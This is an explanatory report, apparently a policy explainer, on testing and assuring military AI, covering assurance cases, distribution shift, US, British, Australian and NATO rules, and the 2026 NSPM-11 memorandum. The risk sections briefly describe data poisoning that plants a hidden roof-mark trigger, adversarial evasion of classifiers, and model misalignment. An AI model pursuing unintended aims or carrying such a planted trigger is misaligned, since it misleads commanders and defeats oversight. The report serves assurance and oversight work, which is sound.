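# Assurance of Military AI: Principles, Testing and National Security Threats

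## What it means to assure a military AI system

Assuring a military AI system means giving commanders, regulators and the public justified confidence that it is safe, secure, lawful and fit for its task. Militaries already need this assurance. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites accounts of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine and of Israel using AI for targeting in Gaza. Engineers have assured aircraft and missiles for decades, and much of their practice carries over to AI. But much of it also assumes that designers wrote down what the machine should do, and most current AI is not built that way.

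### Assurance, testing and the decision to field

Assurance is the process of producing justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements in its intended use. Some writers use the word for the result of that process. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do what its owners intend, without unacceptable risk, for the whole of its life and within a defined scope. Most of them work in the Pentagon's AI office. Their definition allows some risk, so somebody with authority has to decide how much is acceptable. The confidence also applies only within the defined scope, so a system that moves to a new setting needs a new justification. That justification usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument linking claims about a system to the evidence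 for them. Engineers call it a safety case when the claims concern safety.

An imaginary example makes the terms easier to distinguish. A small drone photographs farmland from a few hundred metres up. A classifier, a model that assigns labels to its inputs, flags the images that appear to contain a military vehicle. An analyst looks at the flagged images and decides what to report. The developers trained the classifier on daylight images of one region, taken between spring and autumn. The requirement is that it flag at least 90% of the images that contain a military vehicle and no more than 2% of the rest.

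Testing this classifier produces data. A team runs it on 1,000 labelled images, half of them with a vehicle, and counts 450 correct flags and 10 false alarms. Evaluation is a judgement on those data against stated criteria. The counts meet the requirement, but the images were taken in summer, so an evaluator must also ask whether they support any conclusion about a winter campaign. The official who decides whether to field the classifier then weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions and notes that this official usually sits outside the test organisation. The official may accept a classifier that falls short because analysts have more images than they can look at, or turn down a good one because it costs too much. Either choice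 can be reasonable, so the fact that a force has fielded a system should not be treated as evidence that it works.

Defence bodies use the abbreviation TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for the activities that produce evidence about a system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all British defence projects that include AI, explains the last two terms with an old engineering formula. Verification checks whether the developers built the thing right, and validation checks whether they built the right thing. A classifier that flags nine in ten military vehicles passes verification but fails validation if the analysts needed to know which of those vehicles were ambulances.

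None of this settles what the requirements should be. *Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's account of a 2025 conference at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, separates assurance from "responsible AI", the norms for how a system and the people around it should treat others. Without assurance, nobody can check whether those norms are followed, but it is worse to have assurance without norms, because a competent tester could then certify that a system meets a harmful specification. Official principles, such as those of the Pentagon and the Ministry of Defence, supply some of the norms.

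### Four kinds of system

Recognizing objects in images, as the drone-image classifier does, is the most straightforward military use of AI. According to Afina and Mannsperger, the Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with a commercial image-recognition algorithm readily available online.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends options, such as targets, to a person who decides. A planning program might compare the roads open to a supply convoy, estimate the time and danger on each, and rank them for a logistics officer. The Ministry of Defence also envisages programs that draft courses of action or divide tasks between crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Because the output is advice rather than physical movement, errors can be subtle, and the ministry warns that believable but wrong output may lead operators to make poor decisions.

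The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), quoting a Pentagon directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". For example, a munition might circle over an area, search for the signal of an air-defence radar and dive on the first one it detects. If an operator had chosen that radar beforehand, the same munition would count as semi-autonomous. A weapon that selects its own target is still autonomous if a supervisor can call off the attack. Specialists say a person is in the loop when the system needs their judgement to act, on the loop when they supervise it and can stop it, and out of the loop when it runs without human judgement or supervision.

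Autonomy and AI are different. In the guidebook's terms, autonomy is the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying out the task. The drone-image classifier is AI with very little autonomy. Delegation affects assurance because it shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the people who design, develop and test the machine.

AI agents are the newest kind of military AI system. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. An AI agent is a model with tools, memory and a goal, which takes a series of actions without step-by-step instructions. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. If an officer asks which enemy units threaten a bridge, an agent might search recent reports, run the drone-image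 classifier, compare its flags with a map and draft several responses. The result looks like ordinary decision support, but because the agent chose the sources and the order of work, a tester has to examine a chain of actions instead of a single output. Good test results for a model do not show that an agent built on it will work well, or that the agent will work well once deployed. Richard and colleagues therefore look separately at the model, the agent (the model plus its tools and memory) and the deployed system, which includes other agents, the operators and their organisation.

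### Why methods for conventional weapons software fall short

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes AI with hand-written rules as "just software" and leaves it to standard software tests. New problems arise with machine learning, in which developers supply many examples and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples.

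In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement down to the code that carries it out, and back. If a missile must not arm within 200 metres of its launcher, some line of code compares a distance with 200, and a tester can read that line and try values on either side of it. An image classifier has no such line for "recognise a tank". It may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which in general have no plain meaning in terms of the task. The Ministry of Defence accepts that developers often cannot trace the requirement any further at this point. It asks them to demonstrate instead that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

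The Department of Defense goes further and concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It gives five reasons:

- Outputs are inherently hard to predict in practice.
- A small change in the input can change the output.
- Some models are too complex and opaque to inspect.
- The space of parameters has very many dimensions.
- The output depends in complicated ways on the training data.

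Nobody tests either a large conventional program or a learned model on every possible input. With a conventional program, testers can read the code and infer that it will handle inputs between two tested values much as it handles those values. That inference is much weaker for a learned model. Kapusta and colleagues observe that small changes to the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee the model's behaviour.

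A test score depends on the test data as well as the model. In the test above, 450 of the classifier's 460 flags were right, or 98%. Suppose that over real farmland only one image in a hundred contains a military vehicle. With the same error rates, out of 10,000 images the classifier would flag 90 of the 100 with vehicles and 2% of the 9,900 without, which is 198 false alarms. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or 31%, would be right. An analyst who sees more than two false alarms for each real vehicle may well stop looking closely.

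This is a mild case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. Snow would be a more severe case because it could change the error rates themselves. Developers respond by stating the conditions under which their evidence holds. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which they intend a system to work. For the classifier, these might be daylight, no snow, a height of 200 to 500 metres and one named camera. The Ministry of Defence requires tests across the whole domain, including its edges, and a demonstration that the system behaves safely when an input falls outside it. For robots and autonomous systems from the civilian market, project teams must also identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the product was designed for and those of war. In the United States, the Department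 of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, calls for an independent set of test data that the developers do not see and that includes examples unlike those in training.

Even good evidence that a system works can become outdated. A classifier retrained on winter scenes may get worse at summer ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Conditions can also change after a model is trained, as when an army repaints its trucks. An agent with memory can change without any declared update, because it accumulates material from week to week. The Pentagon's manual extends testing to systems in service and calls for timely detection of data drift. It does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), on the grounds that test procedures for them are immature. It therefore does not cover agents built on frontier models.

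A military AI system faces an enemy who wants it to fail. Ordinary reliability figures describe how often failures happen by chance, but an enemy looks for the rare input that causes one and then supplies it repeatedly. A paint pattern that hides a truck from the classifier might never occur in a million natural images, but an enemy who finds it can put it on every truck. The Department of Defense calls this deliberate deception evasion. For this reason, Afina and Mannsperger distinguish reliability testing, which compares performance with the developer's claims, from robustness testing on unfamiliar inputs and security testing against deliberate attack. The three need different skills, and a system can do well in one and badly in another. An attacker may not even need to make the system fail, because doubt about its outputs can be enough to make commanders hesitate.

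### Ethical, safety and security risks

Kapusta and colleagues adapt their risk terms from a Pentagon safety standard. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, a mishap is an event that causes harm, and risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. Harm includes damage to the mission as well as to people, property, the environment and society, so the classifier overlooking a tank counts as harm. Acceptable risk is often judged by comparison. For a route planner, for example, the Ministry of Defence lets a project argue that the AI is no more likely to fail than the human planner it replaces. The ministry also forbids the use of AI where the assurance process is too uncertain.

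Ethical risk is the risk of discriminatory harm, or of harm for which nobody is held accountable. For example, if a decision-support system that scores people as likely fighters was trained mainly on data from raids on one ethnic group, it may rate innocent members of that group as more dangerous than anybody else. When soldiers then raid the wrong house, the commander can blame the software and the developer can blame the data. An inquiry may struggle to establish who was responsible. Afina and Mannsperger explain that secrecy rules can keep investigators from seeing the source code and documents, and that a large model generates more logs than people can review without the help of other AI systems.

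Safety risk is the risk of unintended failure, with no enemy involved. For example, after the first snowfall the classifier mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, and a tired analyst passes the reports on. With frontier models, safety risk also includes misalignment, in which a model pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended.

Security risk covers attack, theft and sabotage. A contractor paid by an enemy could add training images in which every truck with a certain mark on its roof is labeled "civilian", a form of tampering called data poisoning. The finished classifier might pass its tests and still misclassify military trucks with that mark as civilian. A thief who copies the model can practice evading it in private. Damage can also spread beyond one unit, since a single false detection planted in a warning system could travel through allied networks as an intelligence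 assessment before anyone finds the error.

The families overlap, but defence organisations tend to assign them to separate offices. Kapusta and colleagues describe how this can leave a risk in a robot unexamined. The security team looks for familiar software flaws, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a printed patch in front of the camera could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

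### One's own AI and an adversary's

Everything so far concerns systems that a state owns or buys, whose design, data and developers it can in principle examine. Assessing an adversary's use of AI is a different task. Afina and Mannsperger give the example of cheap commercial drones. The main defence against them is radio jamming, which cuts the link between drone and operator, but a drone that steers by a stored map of the terrain does not depend on that link. They also describe campaigns that use AI to produce persuasive content for narrow audiences, at a scale and precision that older methods of manipulation did not allow.

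Someone assessing the threat from an enemy's AI has no requirements document or cooperative supplier. The assessor wants to know what the enemy could achieve, not whether its tools are dependable, so the standard of success is lower. A program that breaks into a computer network on one attempt in ten would fail almost any assurance process, but it is a serious danger to the network's defender. A commander who lacks evidence that a system is safe has a reason not to field it, but a lack of evidence about an enemy's system is no reason to assume it is harmless.

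The security requirements involve both tasks. The testers of the drone-image classifier cannot decide which disguises and kinds of tampering to try until someone has estimated what the enemy can do.

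## What defence rules and principles require

Testers need requirements to check a system against. Defence organisations have published many since 2020, but their legal force varies widely. A treaty binds a state until the state withdraws, and a statute binds a ministry until the legislature changes it. A minister can rewrite a directive without asking the legislature, and a new president can revoke a predecessor's memorandum. Most detailed rules on military AI are directives, policies or memoranda. Outsiders usually cannot see the evidence of compliance.

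### American principles and the review of autonomous weapons

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, repeats them in full. In shortened form they are:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate levels of judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
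- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for the whole of its life.
- Governable: the system allows people to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

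Reliability and governability are the easiest principles to check. For the drone-image classifier, a tester can ask for the list of uses, run the classifier within them, and then try to switch it off. Equity is harder to check because the principle calls for steps against bias but doesn't specify a result, so a project could take several steps and still field a biased model. Testers also can't check for "appropriate" judgement until somebody decides what level is appropriate.

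The Pentagon tried to close this gap with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022, which divided the work into six areas, including governance, requirements, acquisition and training. Directive 3000.09, revised seven months later, told the Pentagon's research and AI offices to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the pathway, which implies that nobody had yet done so.

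Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012 and requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The text of the directive does not support that statement, since much of it is a procedure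 for approving weapons that choose their own targets.

Developers must put these weapons through rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing. The results must give "sufficient confidence", which the policy does not quantify, that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. They must give the same confidence that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request operator input, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

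Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The first requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. A retrained model could therefore trigger a new review, though much depends on how the responsible service interprets the phrase "substantially differ".

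The exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone against objects such as incoming missiles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under an operator's supervision would therefore be exempt, while the munition that selects an air-defence radar on its own would go to the three officials.

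The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore excludes the drone-image classifier, the convoy planner and most other decision-support software, even software that recommends whom to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated. Such a change would matter most for AI agents, which can influence an attack at several points without releasing a weapon.

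The review procedure is public, but outsiders have almost no way to see how it is applied. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been, were or would be subject to it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming". Congress receives somewhat more information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, and the act for fiscal 2025 calls for regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

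### The turn to speed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy meant to make the American military "AI-first". It sets a target of giving Pentagon users new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. Any testing must fit into those 30 days or continue after people have started using the model. The strategy also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. On a plain reading, the board could waive Directive 3000.09, the ethical principles and the manual on operational tests of AI, since all three are the Pentagon's own policy.

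Hegseth also ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic arose from this demand. Under these terms, contracts no longer include a company's own limits on use, so only the law and the Pentagon's policies apply. This makes the content of those policies more important, and the Pentagon is now revising them.

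President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. One of its four "pillars" is assurance, a term it uses more broadly than usual. Agencies must test AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This second duty protects the supply of AI, so a system can meet it and still be inaccurate. A vendor who pushes an unannounced update could breach it.

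The memorandum defines its four technical terms as abilities:

- Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances "outside intended operating conditions".
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives it has been given.
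- Controllability is the ability to monitor how a system runs and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed".

Robustness goes further than the 2020 principles, which promise testing only within defined uses. The drone-image classifier would have to maintain some level of performance in snow even if its operational design domain excludes snow, though the memorandum doesn't specify that level. Steerability is also new, and it is close to the problem of misalignment because it concerns a model's internal aims as well as its output. Controllability resembles governability but is looser, because the 2020 principle specifies the power to deactivate a system, while "corrective action" could be anything from a warning message to a shutdown. None of the four terms covers what operators need to understand about a system. The memorandum forbids AI that embeds "ideological bias",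 whereas the 2020 principle concerns unintended bias, such as a classifier performing worse on one region's trucks.

Most of the memorandum's orders have deadlines, either 90 days after signature (3 September 2026) or 120 days (3 October).

| Due in 2026 | Task | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | Pentagon |
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
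| 3 September | Classified annex | No office named |
| 3 September | Plan for secure computing, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget director |
| 3 October | Faster purchase of advanced models from several vendors | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence, intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence, National Security Agency (NSA) |
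| 3 October | Shared exchanges for data and models | The same four |
| 3 October | Reserve of AI experts from outside government | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October | AI training curriculum | Pentagon and Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, section 5(e) | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
| 3 October | Standard TEVV methods, section 5(f) | Pentagon through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence |

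There is no public sign that the Pentagon met the deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December article on the department's plans for autonomous weapons, does not mention a new version. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, since the memorandum requires it to issue the update but does not mention publication. It is also unclear whether agencies met the other deadlines. The annex is secret by design, and White House officials review the assurance strategy and the test methods before any publication. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has set dates for fielding. Its new Autonomous Warfare Command is to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to the memo Vincent obtained.

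Observers disagree about how much the rewrite matters. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a 90-day deadline raised doubts about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow a software recommendation. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. His argument is fair for reliability but weaker for harm to civilians, which a weapon can cause while doing what its operators wanted.

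Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and the civil liberties group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights. Section 5(e) makes the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA jointly responsible for a strategy on AI risk and assurance, and section 5(f) assigns the test methods to the same three. Critics' objection that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance is therefore wrong if taken literally.

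A narrower version of the objection is sound. Both sections assign the writing of documents, but neither specifies who will apply the methods to a particular agent or classifier, or who can keep a system out of service when it fails. The strategy in section 5(e) aims only for "baseline AI security practices", so it could be complete without covering misalignment or operators who trust a system too much. Where the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable, it is for its rules on free speech, surveillance and privacy. People outside government cannot enforce any of the memorandum, because it expressly creates no rights that a court could uphold.

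### What Congress has written into law

The yearly defence authorisation acts bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own policies do, because the board that Hegseth created cannot waive a statute. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to form a cross-functional team for assessing and overseeing AI models. The team has until June 2027 to write a common assessment framework for the department. Congress left the Pentagon to decide what the standard will be, and for now the law guarantees only a process for writing it.

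The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would make the senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. An incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not its use in nuclear targeting. The committee nonetheless urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

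NOTUS objects that the draft does not spell out what human judgement would look like. The listed features give the phrase some content, since an inspector could check for a stop control or a targeting log. But they concern the equipment, and would not settle how long an operator must study a target or how many targets one person may approve in an hour. Enforcement is also a weak point. The draft makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

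Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without these rules in force. Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* on 26 October that Congress was still considering safeguards. In the 30 November memo that Vincent describes, the officials building the new command planned to consult Congress about the command's legal powers by the end of December. They wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing powers if no legislation followed.

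### The British directive, step by step

The Ministry of Defence collects its rules in the 2024 directive on dependable AI, known as JSP 936. A project team would first check whether the directive applies, and it nearly always does. The ministry's first example is software that detects objects in surveillance images, so the directive covers the drone-image classifier. It also covers decision-support tools and even language models for personnel work, but not ordinary search engines, predictive text on phones or low-risk office tools. Its scope is far wider than that of Directive 3000.09 because it applies to the use of AI whether or not a weapon is involved.

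The team then has to satisfy five principles, which the ministry first published in 2022:

- Human-centricity: the team considers the system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
- Responsibility: identifiable people answer for the outcomes and have defined means of control.
- Understanding: those who work with the system understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
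- Bias and harm mitigation: the team looks for unintended bias and harm and acts to reduce them.
- Reliability: the team can demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

All five principles rely on "meaningful human control", which the ministry wants to achieve through human involvement suited to the context. Like the United States, it forbids no class of weapon in advance. It declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does its task, not on what the task is. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks success is much more likely.

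The heads of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must put management arrangements in place, and may delegate authority to a Responsible AI Senior Officer. They must make sure this officer has suitable qualifications, experience and resources. The officer works with whoever is in charge of training, so that staff who build or use AI are competent to do so.

Decisions that carry more risk go to more senior levels. Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life, and the confidence they require should match how much users will rely on the system. If an AI component carries a risk rated "major" or above, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level of the AI governance chain. The ministry uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice, so this record is only recommended.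 A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, but must then assess and manage the extra risk.

The duties apply from the initial concept to disposal. They cover planning, requirements, architecture, data, model development, verification and validation, and later changes. They also include the tests at the edges of the operational design domain described above. For AI already in service, teams are to comply as far as possible.

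The ministry calls this work a "shared endeavour" with suppliers. But the directive is addressed to ministry staff, so the contract has to apply its requirements to the supplier. If a team forgets to include access to training data in the contract, it may later be unable to verify the classifier.

In its cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. It asks organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Outsiders can read the rules, with references to internal policy redacted, but when the ministry issued the directive, its template for documenting models, its assurance questions and its case studies were available only internally. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given British project has met the requirements.

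### Australia, NATO and the multilateral texts

Australia released its policy in March 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) has three requirements: obey the law, follow five principles much like the British ones, and apply controls in proportion to risk. It explicitly covers frontier models. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, follows its own framework.

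The policy's distinctive element is the Accountable Officer. At every stage of a system's life, one identifiable official holds this role and cannot transfer accountability for the system to the machine. For instance, when the system moves from purchase into service, the outgoing officer must document the handover and pass on the known risks, limits and controls. The role addresses cases where the commander blames the software and the developer blames the data. The officer also chooses the "control model", which is how people direct the system. The options range from direct human supervision to machines that work with other machines, so this policy does not require a person in the loop either.

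One of the Australian principles, that the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs must be "traceable", may be hard to meet. Engineers can log which image produced which flag in the drone-image classifier, but they often cannot explain why. The policy does not specify whether logging is enough or whether engineers must also be able to explain the flag. It names outside bodies with powers to inquire, including parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for intelligence agencies, an inspector-general.

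NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely follow the five American principles, with lawfulness added. The NATO principles are political commitments among allies, and each member carries them out through its own rules.

| | US principles and Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | UK | Australia | NATO |
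|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Principles: all Pentagon AI. Directive: weapons only | AI across national security agencies | Nearly all defence AI | Nearly all defence AI | AI in allied defence |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Respect for the chain of command | "Meaningful human control" | Control model suited to the system | Appropriate judgement and care |
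| Who answers | Three senior officials approve certain weapons | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties | Risk owners and senior responsible officers | One Accountable Officer at each stage | Left to members |
| Understanding | Traceable | No requirement | Understanding | Explainable | Explainable and traceable |
| Bias | Minimise unintended bias | No "ideological bias" | Mitigate bias and harm | Mitigate bias and harm | Minimise unintended bias |
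| Shutting down | Must be able to deactivate | "Corrective action as needed" | Part of human control | Provision for failure | Must be able to deactivate |

All of these texts require reliability and compliance with the law, but none specifies a failure rate that would disqualify a system. They differ most on who is accountable for a system and whether operators must understand it. If an allied force shares a targeting tool with the United States, its own rules could therefore require an explanation that American presidential policy does not.

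The wider international texts are less demanding. The Australian policy implements three of them: the Call to Action (2023) and Blueprint for Action (2024) from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and the American-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy (2023). None of the three is legally binding or provides for inspectors.

### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

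The reviewing lawyers first check whether the weapon is specifically prohibited, as chemical arms are. They then ask whether it by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The answers hardly change from one battlefield to the next for a rifle, but they depend on software and surroundings for a weapon that selects its own targets. The radar-hunting munition may distinguish an air-defence radar from a civilian weather radar over open desert but confuse the two near an airport. The lawyers might then approve it only for the desert, which would give the operational design domain legal weight.

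Learning systems also make it hard to decide when a review is finished, because a retrained model may behave like a new weapon even if its hardware is unchanged. Australia tells its staff to seek legal advice as early as possible and to establish which stages of the life cycle need a review. Whether to review decision-support software is less settled, and states can differ. A program that ranks targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it may belong to a "means or method of warfare".

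Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 creates no body to check the result and does not require states to publish it, so outsiders can seldom learn even that a review took place. The reviewing lawyers depend on testers to tell them, for example, how often a munition mistakes a weather radar for a military one and how many trials that figure is based on.

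## How an assurance argument works and how much testing it needs

A reviewing lawyer needs both an error rate and an explanation of why a rate measured on a test range should hold for the weapon in use. An assurance case puts that explanation in writing so that people who did not build the system can check it for mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to formal safety cases in the British nuclear industry in 1965. It also cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in a standard graphical notation.

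### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

A claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. These definitions follow *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), by Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency.

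Assurance cases sometimes leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for frontier models in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reader can confirm that the tests took place, but cannot see why passing them would make an attack unlikely.

An argument also depends on assumptions, which the international standard for assurance cases requires authors to state. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The safety argument assumes that a worker's body heat shows through whatever the worker is wearing. If it does not, the machine may hit someone even if the camera works perfectly.

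Engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater, meaning a condition or gap that would weaken or invalidate the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The claim fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A defeater can undermine the claim itself, the evidence or the reasoning that connects them.

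The top claim for the drone-image classifier might be that it helps analysts find military vehicles without unacceptable risk when the images are taken in daylight, without snow, by the named camera from 200 to 500 metres. Four sub-claims could support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| It flags at least 90% of images with a military vehicle and at most 2% of the rest | Test on 1,000 labelled images | Test images resemble those in use | All the test images date from summer |
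| It gives a warning instead of a flag when an image falls outside the stated conditions | Trials with snow, dusk and other heights | The trials cover the unsuitable images that will occur | Light frost passes for bare soil |
| Nobody has tampered with the data or the model | Records of where each image came from; tests with planted marks | The supplier's records are honest | A contractor changed labels before the records began |
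| Analysts check each flag before they report a vehicle | Exercise with analysts at a realistic workload | War will not bring a much heavier workload | Analysts stop looking after too many false alarms |

The argument linking the four sub-claims to the top claim assumes that the classifier can cause harm in only four ways: too many errors, use outside its conditions, tampering, and careless analysts. But all four sub-claims could be true of a classifier that flags a military ambulance as readily as a tank. If analysts need to tell the two apart, the top claim is false, and the team has to add a fifth sub-claim.

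Once someone has raised a defeater, the team can collect more evidence, change the system or narrow the claim. For example, it could photograph the same farmland in April and October, or limit the top claim to summer. It could also record the doubt as a residual risk, which a named official accepts or refuses. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that teams track defeaters inconsistently and document them poorly. They propose a standard card that records who raised each doubt, which part of the system it concerns and how the team answered it. So far they have tried it on two case studies.

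### Prepare, establish, maintain

The framework Kapusta and colleagues published in April 2025 organises this work into three phases. The top-level claim, taken from their definition of assurance, is always that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. Each project team then writes its own sub-claims.

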